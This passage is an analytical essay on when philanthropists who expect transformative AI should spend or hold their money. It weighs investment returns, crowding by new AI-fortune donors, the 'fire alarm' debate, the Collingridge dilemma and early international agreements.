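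MacAskill and Davidson also expect prices to shift faster than large institutions can adapt, which would temporarily create "crazy philanthropic bargains" for quicker actors. They think, for example, that the patent system stops making sense when cognitive labour is abundant. A donor might pay a small sum to have AI systems develop a drug, then give the formula away while drug companies are still planning around twenty-year monopolies. But these bargains would last only until other buyers noticed them, and donors who made their fortunes in AI will probably be among the first, so a donor who waits can't count on having the bargains to herself.

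Finally, MacAskill and Davidson think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion that follows human-level AI, so they don't treat the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline for spending. Some problems will hardly exist before the explosion. For example, they discuss a world in which only a small elite can get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor cannot pay for wider access to that advice until it exists.

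They raise several objections to their own view, including that new money may crowd out the donor's, that a richer world may offer worse opportunities, and that spending too much can attract grifters or distort a field. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

There is a simpler objection to their expected returns. Under Carol N's reply to MacAskill on the website of the grantmaking platform Manifund, one commenter doubted that outsized returns could be so easy to get. Manifund answered that the obvious AI investments had done far better than the market over the previous couple of years. The commenter replied that if the chipmaker Nvidia were obviously going to keep making huge profits, more people would buy its shares. That seems right, because a share price already reflects what buyers expect, and past gains are no evidence that buyers still expect too little.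 The donor can count on a tenfold return only if she believes she understands AI better than most people who invest in it. Some investors who believed this in 2020 were right, though it was easier to invest early then.

Even if the average return is as high as MacAskill and Davidson think, she cannot multiply it by the average value of a later dollar. Suppose there is an even chance of a boom or a slump. In the boom her money grows twentyfold, but so much other money is around that a dollar does a tenth of the good it does today. In the slump her money halves and a dollar does as much good as it does now. Average growth is 10.25 and the average value of a dollar is 0.55, which makes holding look 5.6 times as good as spending. The correct calculation takes each case separately:

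½ × (20 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 1) = 1.25.

Holding still wins, but by a quarter.

### A smaller share of a larger sum

Carol N accepts that AI investments may do very well, but objects that the people who will be giving the most in a few years already own them. When she wrote in August 2026, many donors had committed to give away fortunes in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies but had not yet been able to sell. She uses what she calls a simple model, in which a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. Under that model, a donor's money has more impact if it is given before these people start giving.

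In Carol N's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. Or she could wait until her $1 billion has grown to $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that new donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, and her share of the funding will be only 1 per cent.

Her share falls because others go from giving $1 billion a year to giving $100 billion, before any growth in investments, and not because AI shares rise. If others were already giving $100 billion a year, her $1 billion would be about 1 per cent of the total today and her $10 billion would be about 1 per cent later. Carol N's argument is therefore a reason to spend before the new donors arrive, but not a reason to hurry once they have. *we need unhobbled donors* likewise says that people willing to fund projects before the wave of new money have unusual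 leverage. That period may be short, since Asterisk expected in July that people with AI fortunes would soon be able to turn hundreds of billions of dollars into cash.

Her figure for the new money may also be too high. A trillion dollars a year would be well above all charitable giving in the United States today, which is around $600 billion. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. He thought they might give away 10 per cent a year, or $40 billion, but stressed how uncertain both numbers were. Reich noted that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, which here would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

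The other doubtful assumption is that impact is proportional to share. The table compares giving $1 billion now with giving $10 billion later, after everyone's AI shares have grown tenfold. In the third column, what all donors achieve together grows with the square root of their total spending. In the fourth it grows with the logarithm, so that each doubling of the total adds the same amount of good. (The units of the two columns are not comparable.)

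| Her gift, and what others give that year | Her share | Good she adds, square-root returns | Good she adds, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion now, others $1 billion | 50% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| $10 billion later, others $50 billion (about Reich's rate) | 17% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| $10 billion later, others $400 billion (Berger's rate) | 2.4% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| $10 billion later, others $1 trillion (Carol N's example) | 1% | 0.16 | 0.01 |

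With logarithmic returns, she should give now in every case. With square-root returns, she should wait if others will be giving less than about $140 billion a year. If returns did not diminish, $10 billion would do ten times as much as $1 billion, whatever anyone else gave.

A donor's share of the money matters most when donors are competing for something in fixed supply. Carol N expects people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections. If campaign spending rises tenfold, a donor needs ten times as much money to have the same effect, because there are still only 100 senators. The same goes for hiring the few people who understand a subject, since more money mostly raises their salaries. The absolute sum matters more when a donor is buying something with its own price that few others want, such as equipment for detecting new viruses or ten years of a philosopher's time.

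A donor should therefore compare her money with what others spend on her particular problem. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety, so a donor in that field may face more crowding than donors in philanthropy as a whole. But the new donors will not all want what she wants. The OpenAI Foundation holds roughly half of the money, and a donor who wants to fund stricter regulation of AI companies, for example, may find that little of the new money goes to that cause. Trammell argues in the interview that most of the value of waiting comes from the cases where others still neglect what the patient donor cares about.

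Other donors may also respond to what she does. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, notes that a philanthropist who is not the only funder has to consider how her spending schedule affects when other funders spend. If she pays for a project now, a newcomer may leave the funding to her permanently, but if she waits, the newcomer may pay for it in 2028. When the newcomer is likely to pay later, paying now only starts the project two years earlier. She should value the grant by the benefit of those two years, which is sometimes large, and not by the benefit of the whole project.

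### If AI shares fall

Berger warned that his estimate of the new money depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies. If AI shares fell by 80 per cent, a donor with $1 billion in them would have $200 million, and most of the new donors would lose the same proportion of their wealth. Her share of total giving would barely change, but her grantees would still have to pay rent and salaries, and many of their other funders would have lost money at the same time. A dollar kept in government bonds could do an unusual amount of good that year, so she has a reason to keep some of her money out of AI even if she expects AI shares to do best on average.

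Diminishing returns also mean that an investment can grow on average yet reduce the average good a donor does. An investment with a 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold and a 90 per cent chance of losing half its value grows by 45 per cent on average. If the good a donor does rises with the square root of her spending, the same investment reduces that good by about 5 per cent on average.

A crash would do less harm if it came because AI progress had stalled, since the technology would then be further away and she would have time to rebuild. The greater danger is that shares collapse while the technology keeps advancing, for example because competition has wiped out profits or a government has taken over the leading companies. She would then lose her money just as she meant to spend it. To make 10 to 100 times her money, she needs AI to be transformative and the profits to go to shareholders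 in companies she can invest in.

### Whether money will still buy influence

Carol N also argues that MacAskill is describing a world where humans have already lost influence. To her, waiting until AI is even better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. She would rather spend while people still have some power, and use today's AI systems for the many tasks they can already do.

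The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a commenter quotes under the forum version of Carol N's post. He thinks that by the time a patient donor spends her money, either people will be dead or have lost, or they will be winning, with plenty of funding and the best opportunities gone. Reich makes a milder version of the second point in the Asterisk discussion, saying that if AI brings abundance within ten or twenty years, fewer causes may need charity, and the case for spending now becomes much stronger.

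Mowshowitz leaves out the case where people are still in charge but have not settled what to do with the technology. Under the same post, Carol N explains why MacAskill gives this case so much weight. He thinks that if humanity survives, possible futures vary enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best ones is worth more than preventing extinction. Many of the choices that separate a good future from a mediocre one could come late, when a donor may see them more clearly. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has much less reason to hold money, because she has to spend it before the takeover would happen.

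Whether a donor should hold her money depends partly on how AI shares perform, because very high returns can make up for a low chance that money will still buy influence after the transition. Suppose she puts that chance at 20 per cent. If her money grows tenfold, holding is better provided that a later dollar, if it still buys influence, does more than half as much good as a dollar today. If her money only doubles, the later dollar must do more than two and a half times as much good.

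### Whether investing in AI speeds it up

Mowshowitz adds that investing in AI, if anything, accelerates the problem that the donor wants to solve. The size of this effect depends on what she buys. If she buys new shares from an AI company, it can spend her money on chips and staff. The company gets nothing directly when she buys existing shares from another investor, but a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. One donor's purchases will hardly affect companies of this size, but her grants will hardly change the course of AI either, so she can't dismiss the harm as small and has to compare it with the good that the extra money will do.

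An early Anthropic employee who sold their shares would probably not slow anything down, since somebody else would own them instead.

Owning AI shares could also change what a donor is willing to fund. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion of these shares pays for a campaign for stricter safety rules. If the campaign succeeds and the rules reduce the share price by a tenth, the foundation loses $1 billion. Its trustees could sell before the campaign begins, but they would give up the growth they had held the shares for.

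## Opportunities that nobody sees in advance

A donor who saves her money for a decisive moment needs a trigger, an event or measurement that will prompt her to start spending. She must be able to observe it while her money can still make a difference. But some decisive moments come without any sign that an outsider would notice, and a donor who is waiting for a sign will miss them, however much her money has grown. If these moments account for much of the good that money could do, waiting is a worse plan than her investment returns suggest.

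She could spend on a fixed schedule, such as a tenth of the fund every year, instead of waiting for a sign. That is safer, but she would spend most of the money in ordinary years and give up much of what she hoped to gain by waiting for an extraordinary one.

### Hindsight, short notice and closed doors

A donor can miss a decisive moment because people recognise it only afterwards, because they see it coming only days or weeks ahead, or because only those already involved can see it.

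The early church councils were mostly opportunities that people recognised only afterwards. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell says that the councils' rulings on matters that may have seemed fairly small, such as circumcision, affected billions of people and lasted because religious rules acquire a certain sanctity. Wiblin adds that people later forget why a decision was made, which makes it harder to reopen. Those who attended the Council of Jerusalem, in about the year 50, presumably knew that the question mattered to their own congregations, but they could not have known how many congregations there would one day be. A patient donor at the time would have had no reason to spend that year. The philosopher Nick Beckstead makes a similar point in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), where he says that nobody could have predicted the lasting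 effects of the life of Jesus.

In a sudden crisis, people can see the stakes but have little time to act. President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 22 October 1962, and the worst was over by 28 October. Even if money could have helped, a donor would have had six days to find something useful to buy and somebody to run it.

The American constitution is a different case, because Trammell says that John Adams did recognise the stakes. Adams expected the institutions he was helping to set up to govern a large part of the world for thousands of years. (Trammell describes him as helping to write the federal constitution. Adams had drafted the constitution of Massachusetts, but he was in London as American minister when the federal convention met in 1787.) But the delegates in Philadelphia met in secret and had officially come to revise an older agreement, so an outsider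 that June could not easily tell that they were writing a new constitution. Even a donor who knew the stakes would not have known from that alone what to fund. Beckstead observes that the framing of the constitution clearly could change the world's course, but that it would have been hard to specify in advance which concrete measures to take.

Trammell's account of a pivotal moment rules out some of these cases. It requires events to be sensitive enough for a small push to change them, but predictable enough for someone to know which way to push. If nobody could have predicted what a grant would do, a donor who missed the moment lost nothing she could have used. Many moments that people recognise only afterwards are probably like this, so they matter less to a donor's choice than their enormous consequences suggest.

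Hindsight can also make early spending look better than it was. When Wiblin asks what a thoughtful foundation could have done with its money in 1960 or 1900, Trammell suspects the question is a bit of a trick, because we pick out the people who were already working on what turned out to matter and imagine giving them the money. Donors at the time didn't know who those people were, just as we don't know who their equivalents are today. Lempel answers that an altruist in the 1950s, 60s or 70s might well have made preventing nuclear war a priority, and that eliminating smallpox was a priority too. Those are good examples of money well spent early, but donors didn't need unusual foresight to see those problems.

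### Would COVID-19 have been the moment?

The interview with Trammell appeared on 17 March 2020, six days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. He had recorded it some months earlier, so Wiblin and colleagues asked him whether the pandemic was the sort of moment patient donors should be saving for. By their account, he thought it unlikely, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors are happy to spend on that kind of crisis, as far as spending can help. He thought patient donors should wait until they were rich enough to do more about similar crises or to pay for more substantial preparation. Otherwise, they should wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects, not just unusually severe ones.

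This rule follows from Trammell's view, but it is very hard to apply. In March 2020 nobody knew how long the pandemic's effects would last. The deaths and lost income would end, but the pandemic might also leave behind new laws, new vaccine technology or a lasting distrust of public health officials. To apply the rule, a donor would have had to forecast all of these during the emergency. She could also put off spending indefinitely by telling herself that she would be able to do more once she was richer.

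Under this rule, she would also pay less attention to events that look important. If she is waiting for a moment with long-lasting effects, it may look more like the early Christians' dispute over circumcision in Jerusalem, around the year 50, than like the start of the pandemic in March 2020. She needs a criterion for spending that the dispute would have met and the pandemic would not. If she picks an obvious sign, governments and other donors will respond to it too.

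It is hard to recognise the decisive moment when it comes. Suppose that over twelve years the donor sees twenty events that might be that moment, and exactly one of them is. Her rule for when to spend has an 80 per cent chance of being triggered by the real one and a 20 per cent chance of being triggered by each of the others. If she spends everything the first time the rule is triggered, the money has only about a 20 per cent chance of going to the real moment, because a false alarm will probably come first.

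Suppose she uses a much stricter trigger, with a 40 per cent chance of going off for the decisive moment and a 2 per cent chance for each of the others. The chance that she spends her money at the decisive moment rises to about 33 per cent, even though the trigger will probably miss it. So Trammell has good reason to tell patient donors to resist most temptations to spend, but a donor who follows that advice runs a large risk of missing the moment she was saving for.

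### The fire-alarm debate

In AI, the debate about triggers has mostly been about whether there will be a clear warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who plan to start work when the technology is clearly near will never get a clear enough sign.

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays outwardly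 calm while checking on the others, who look calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. He thinks it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish about going.

Yudkowsky expects no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because even the people who build a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, but three years later he oversaw one at the University of Chicago. By the final months Fermi knew what was coming because he had seen all the latest results, while most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines after Hiroshima.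 Yudkowsky concludes that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else judges it from what they themselves know.

These two stories are hand-picked, and plenty of people must have said "fifty years" and been right. Yudkowsky accepts this. He claims that not knowing how to build something feels much the same when it is two years away as when it is fifty years away, so the feeling is no use for deciding when to start spending.

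He also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. One said AI would not score 80 or 90 per cent on a test of common sense in language, where the best result was then between 50 and 60 per cent. A few months later, the best result on that test had risen a lot, though it did not reach 80 per cent.

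Yudkowsky's evidence from surveys is weaker than it looks. In one survey, machine-learning researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 121 years when the question was worded one way, and within 44 years when it was worded a similar way. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that they were giving estimates they had no way to make. But a commenter under his essay pointed out that the group that answered 121 years had already given dates for individual occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Either way, the survey average moved by 77 years with the wording, so a donor should not tie her spending to it.

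When a machine passes a famous test, people can always argue that the test was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky agrees that this was mostly the right lesson to draw when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other achievements people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these, and there was never wide agreement that any of them meant AGI was about to arrive.

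Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay offers a simple model of how there could be no warning. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty rolls, and just before the roll that produces the 1, you should still expect to need twenty more. Suppose a technology has the same one-in-twenty chance of arriving each year. A donor who plans to spend once the expected wait falls below five years will never spend, even though there is a 46 per cent chance that the technology arrives within twelve years. Real technologies usually give more warning than a die, but the example shows that a donor can reason correctly about the evidence and still choose a condition for spending that is never met.

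Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky four years later in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (Grace, 2021). She agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but doubts that alarms work as he describes or that people usually need one. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and responded readily when someone in an official-looking vest told them to leave. She thinks alarms help in several ordinary ways, such as waking people up, giving them a reason to leave that isn't just their own nervousness, and making an unpleasant noise that people want to get away from.

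In her account, concern about most dangers builds gradually. Someone mentions a smell, someone else goes to look, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others. She cites the ozone hole and early genetic engineering as dangers people acted on without any single event settling the matter. She admits that this process is not obviously good enough for AI. But she doesn't think that someone whose best guess was to do nothing should act merely because no alarm is coming. She thinks they should read the evidence as it arrives and correct for the social pressure to look calm.

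Events since 2017 partly fit both accounts. Yudkowsky was right that experts would keep disagreeing about dates, as Ord, MacAskill and the superforecasters still do. But much as Grace would have predicted, a lot of money and many researchers have moved into AI safety without an alarm, though they may turn out to have moved too late.

Grace's picture has a practical advantage for a donor, who can respond to partial evidence with part of her money and doesn't have to be sure that the moment has come. In the example with twenty possible moments, the looser trigger did badly because the first false alarm used up the whole fund. If the donor instead spends only a fifth of the fund each time the looser trigger goes off, and the good she does grows with the square root of her spending, she does about as well as she would by spending everything when the stricter trigger goes off.

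Unlike the students in the smoky room, a donor can also act without anyone else's agreement. She needs only a sign that she accepts herself, whereas Yudkowsky's alarm is one that everybody accepts. *AI fire alarm scenarios* defines an alarm as, roughly, something that would make 90 per cent of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. She could start spending when 30 per cent of them sounded that worried. This is harder for a foundation with nine trustees, since each may be waiting to see whether the others look worried.

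Although they disagree about alarms, Yudkowsky and Grace both give reasons for writing the plan down early. Yudkowsky uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of astronomers learning that aliens will land in thirty years. If someone said it was too early to prepare, Yudkowsky would ask when each step should start, and he would conclude that anyone without a schedule was procrastinating. Grace points out that people built fire alarms, and that someone who writes a cautious policy long before an emergency does not look frightened. Trustees could agree this year, for example, to release a fifth of the fund if two governments open formal talks on limiting AI, and another fifth in 2031 regardless of events. They would still argue about whether the talks were formal enough, but the 2031 release would not depend on such a judgement.

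### Aiming at something nobody can see

Even if some of the best opportunities of the next twelve years come without warning, it does not follow that a donor should fund a particular safety technique this year, because nobody can aim a grant at an opportunity they cannot foresee. A donor in the year 40 who gave all his silver to the best project he knew of would probably have done no more to influence the Council of Jerusalem than the donor in Antioch who kept his in a chest.

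It matters which part of an opportunity is hidden. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), released in October 2017, Beckstead, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said that he wanted more people to work on preparing for pandemics. He mentioned faster ways of immunising a population, drugs that work against many different viruses, and cheaper tests. COVID-19 appeared about two years later. Beckstead had not predicted the virus or the date, and the work he described did not depend on either. Anyone can see that there will be more pandemics, so a donor can aim at the problem without knowing when the next one will come. The case for funding such work early rests on what people can already see, and the existence of unseen opportunities adds nothing to it.

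Unforeseen opportunities give a donor a reason to have people in place who could notice and use them. In the table below, an established presence means a lasting organisation close to the technology, whose staff know the subject and already have decision-makers' trust. Funding one is a form of capacity spending. A cash reserve is money the donor can send within days.

| The decisive moment is | Cash reserve | Early direct spending | Established presence |
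|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised only afterwards | No help, since she has no reason to spend it | Helps only by luck | Helps mostly by luck, if good people happen to be taking part |
| Seen at very short notice | Helps if there is someone ready to use the money | Helps if an existing project happens to fit | Helps, but staff may need extra money quickly |
| Seen only by those involved | No help until one of them contacts her | Helps if the project has brought her grantees inside | Helps most, because her own people can see it |

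A reserve and an established presence are more useful together. Someone has to be able to use the reserve, and an organisation with no spare money may be unable to hire lawyers or fly its experts to the talks. Neither helps much with opportunities that people recognise only afterwards, and a donor probably has to accept missing most of those.

Maintaining a presence need not use up most of the fund. Ten people at $200,000 each cost $2 million a year. At a 5 per cent return, the donor would have to set aside about $18 million of her $100 million to pay them for twelve years, while the other $82 million grew to nearly $150 million. Trammell argues that the benefit falls off quickly after the first few people. He imagines a constitutional convention after a third world war, where it might be really important to have at least one lobbyist who cares about the very long term, but a second would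 matter less. He uses this example to argue for a fund that can take advantage of such moments. However, the lobbyist also has to know the delegates, and the fund cannot buy those relationships in the week the convention opens.

The main risk is building a presence in the wrong place. Ten experts in Washington may be no use if the important decision is made in Beijing or inside a company. A donor could instead put two people in each of five places, but two people may be too few to win anyone's trust.

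### Broad and targeted efforts

If she doesn't know where the decisive moment will be, she might try to make improvements that would help wherever it is. Beckstead's thesis distinguishes broad attempts to shape the far future from targeted ones. Trying to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth is targeted because it aims at one specific effect, while improving education for talented children is broad because nobody can foresee its benefits in detail. Beckstead places teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as between addressing particular pivotal challenges and improving humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever comes.

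The case for broad efforts rests largely on how badly people in the past would have chosen specific projects to help the future. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes several versions of this argument. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. Drafting designs for a telephone would be pointless, because he knows almost nothing about how one might work. He would do better to become a teacher, or to oppose political and religious threats to science. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, who would almost certainly have picked the wrong concrete issue but might have guessed that peace, wise reflection and good institutions would still matter.

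Ord replies that these comparisons may mislead, because most of the existential risk we now face comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, which someone in 1500 could not have worked on. He adds that broad efforts already receive tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted ones, so an extra dollar should achieve more on targeted work, even for people who disagree somewhat about the merits of each. Beckstead himself had become less sceptical of targeted changes by his 2017 interview.

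Ord's argument seems stronger for a donor who expects a transformative technology within fifteen years. Bell patented the telephone in 1876, so the reader in 1500 had almost four centuries for his good works to spread. But a ten-year-old who moves to a better school in 2027 will be only twenty-two in 2039, and is unlikely to be advising a president. $100 million is also tiny compared with what the world already spends on schools.

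But some work on a single subject is useful in many situations. A group of people who understand AI, and whom officials trust, could help with a treaty, an accident or a badly drafted law, so a donor can support them without guessing which it will be. In the 2017 interview, Beckstead wanted more people to take jobs in the American government that could be relevant to AI. He also thought it very hard to achieve something great as a side project, and hoped more people would work on these problems full time. Such people are useful for much the same reason as the teacher in 1500, but they are close to the technology and can be ready within a few years.

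### Paying a few people to watch

The donor might not need so many people in place. She could pay three or four experts to follow the technology closely and warn her when something important is about to happen, and keep nearly all her money invested until then. One team could warn every donor, so each would pay very little. This plan is sensible for dangers that build up slowly and leave measurable traces. Grace's account of the ozone hole begins with a small group of worried people who went looking for evidence, and governments acted once a national scientific body had confirmed it.

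However, the watchers have to know what to look for and be able to see it. If they watch for signs of dangerous AI systems, they may overlook a committee that is quietly deciding who will own the profits. Yudkowsky argues that a good sign of an approaching breakthrough is likely to appear first inside the leading project, and the people there may have promised not to discuss it. A watcher who relied on published papers would have missed the first nuclear chain reaction, which was achieved in secret on a squash court in Chicago.

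Then the donor has to believe them. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have picked out someone good at predicting breakthroughs from all the enthusiasts and sceptics talking at once. People also tend to discount warnings from those whose salaries depend on the danger, as a paid watcher's does. Even perfect judgement would not fully protect her reputation. Suppose her estimates are always accurate, and she gives a warning whenever she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a decisive moment has come. There is still a 73 per cent probability that her first three warnings will all be false alarms, and after that the donor may have stopped listening.

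The donor can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand what each warning means and by releasing only a small part of the fund each time. She can reduce the problem of secrecy only by having watchers who take part in the work, as researchers or advisers whom insiders already consult. They cost more than someone who reads the news, but they can act on what they see. If one of them learns on Tuesday that a committee will settle its rules on Friday, permission to spend $1 million without asking the donor may be more useful than warning her.

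## Opportunities that must be taken early

Other opportunities are already visible but won't last until a patient donor is ready to spend. David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, gave one reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify interfering. Once they can see the harm, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

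A toy model shows how the dilemma affects timing. Suppose a donor can pay for one push on a technology's direction at some point in the next twelve years. Today she is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way, but by the end she will know for certain which way is right. Meanwhile, her influence over the technology shrinks to nothing. If her confidence rises and her influence falls at constant rates, and a wrong push does as much harm as a right one does good, her best time to push is after six years, when she is 75 per cent sure. If she waits until she is 90 per cent sure, she can expect to achieve over a third less.

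In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of his work, Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge thought that people would always make mistakes about technology, so he wanted them to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply, rather than try to forecast better. He advised keeping several options open, moving in small steps, and preferring low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. In his case studies, which included nuclear power, high-rise buildings and the American space shuttle, the inflexible technologies had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure.

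AI is a mixed case by these standards. A giant data centre has most of the bad features, but a company can replace one AI model with another in a day. Whatever people have built around the models, such as an army that can't fight without them, will be harder to undo.

On Collingridge's advice, the donor should spend early on keeping the rules for AI easy to change, for example by paying lawyers to draft expiry dates into new laws. She can do this before she knows which rules are right. If such work meant the technology lost only half its flexibility over the twelve years, instead of all of it, her best time to push in the toy model would be at the very end, and the push would do twice as much good. A little early spending on flexibility can therefore make it safe to hold the rest of her money until later.

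Genus and Stirling also find gaps in Collingridge's approach. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but he didn't explain how to decide who they are or how they could prevail against powerful interests. His small steps also fit badly with problems that call for large and urgent changes, such as climate change. That second gap is serious for AI, because a government that takes one careful step and studies the results for three years may find that the systems it studied are no longer in use.

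### Which problems can wait for better AI

Collingridge assumed that people would have to correct a technology's problems themselves, but with AI, they might be able to leave some of the problems to later AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who would leave nearly all of them. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve whatever problems remain. The sceptic concludes that people should work only on alignment now.

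MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the case for waiting for some kinds of work. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people do, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late. Even so, they would like at least a few people to become experts in these areas.

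But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. In one of their examples, a small group seizes control of a country using AI systems that are capable enough for this but well short of superintelligence. When superintelligence arrives, nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power, because the group controls it. They expect this danger to come before that of AI systems taking over by themselves, since a takeover is surely easier with the help of people who already hold some power.

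In other cases, the chance to address a problem comes long before the problem does. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected that countries would probably make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the 1967 treaty, has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so the next could still be in force when companies are able to mine the solar system. But an agreement can last and still leave much unsettled. The 1967 treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but in 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract there.

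People can also act now to change when they get help from AI, who gets it and what it is like. Officials in sensitive jobs often can't use the most powerful models because of procurement rules and worries about data. People could start now to streamline the rules and build systems secure enough for these officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful when AI is advancing very fast. This work seems to merit early money even from a donor otherwise inclined to wait, because it makes later AI more useful for every other problem. But governments have their own reasons to do it, so the donor should find out whether it would happen without her.

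If an opportunity closes early, a donor can still wait until there is just enough time left to do the work. If it closes in year eight and the work takes three years, she can hold her money until year five. Trammell applies this reasoning to research in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. If a question takes 20 years to answer, and the answer will only affect what people fund in a hundred years' time, he would start in year 80, when there will be much more money for it. Only research that could change the spending schedule itself has to come first. Wiblin remarked that this is the research Trammell does.

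The donor usually won't know the closing date, so planning around the average is risky. Suppose the window is equally likely to close at the end of any year from the fourth to the twelfth. The average is still year eight, but if she starts her three years of work at the end of year five, she has only a five-in-nine chance of finishing in time. She would be certain to finish in time if she started at the end of year one.

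The chance to save at high interest rates may also be temporary. Trammell suggests that patient investors will come to own more and more of the world and interest rates will fall, so nobody will be able to buy influence over the distant future so cheaply again. Wiblin found this a little odd, since interest rates have been high for as long as people have lent money, and Trammell conceded that he had a point. Even if Trammell is right, the process would take far longer than the dozen years that matter to a donor who expects AI to transform the world soon.

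### Agreements that depend on uncertainty

Some opportunities last only until people learn how an uncertain event turns out. You can insure a house against lightning, for example, only before lightning strikes it. Fin Moorhouse applies this idea to AI in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), arguing that people will make certain valuable agreements early or not at all.

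His main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1, and each has an even chance of winning. Moorhouse assumes that both care about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each of them as a guaranteed

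√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

If they agree to split the resources evenly, each gets 5,000, or fifty times as much. But once one side has clearly won, it has no reason to share.

The same assumption gives the smallest share that each side would accept at other odds.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Can they agree on an even split? |
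|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No |

An even split remains possible until one side is about 92 per cent likely to win. So there may be more time to make a deal than "early or never" suggests, although Moorhouse shows that the two sides should expect to gain less from a deal the longer they wait.

Overconfidence could close the opportunity for a deal much sooner. If each government believes it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no split can satisfy both. The example also depends heavily on how leaders value resources. A leader who wants as many units as possible would value an even chance of winning them all at about 5,000 units, and so would gain nothing by agreeing to an even split.

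Even if both sides sign, the winner has to keep its word when it could take everything, and no court can force it to. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches, as they might under an arms control treaty with inspections. They could also authorize AI systems or a jointly built military force to enforce the terms. He is fairly unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. That hope seems mostly unwarranted for an early deal, because the two governments would have to decide whether to trust enforcement systems that nobody had tested.

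People may also sign too soon. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. To limit this danger, Moorhouse proposes capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, and letting the parties cancel a deal that an agreed AI model later judges to have been badly conceived. Governments could also give their agreements an expiry date, but each side might then race to become stronger before renegotiating.

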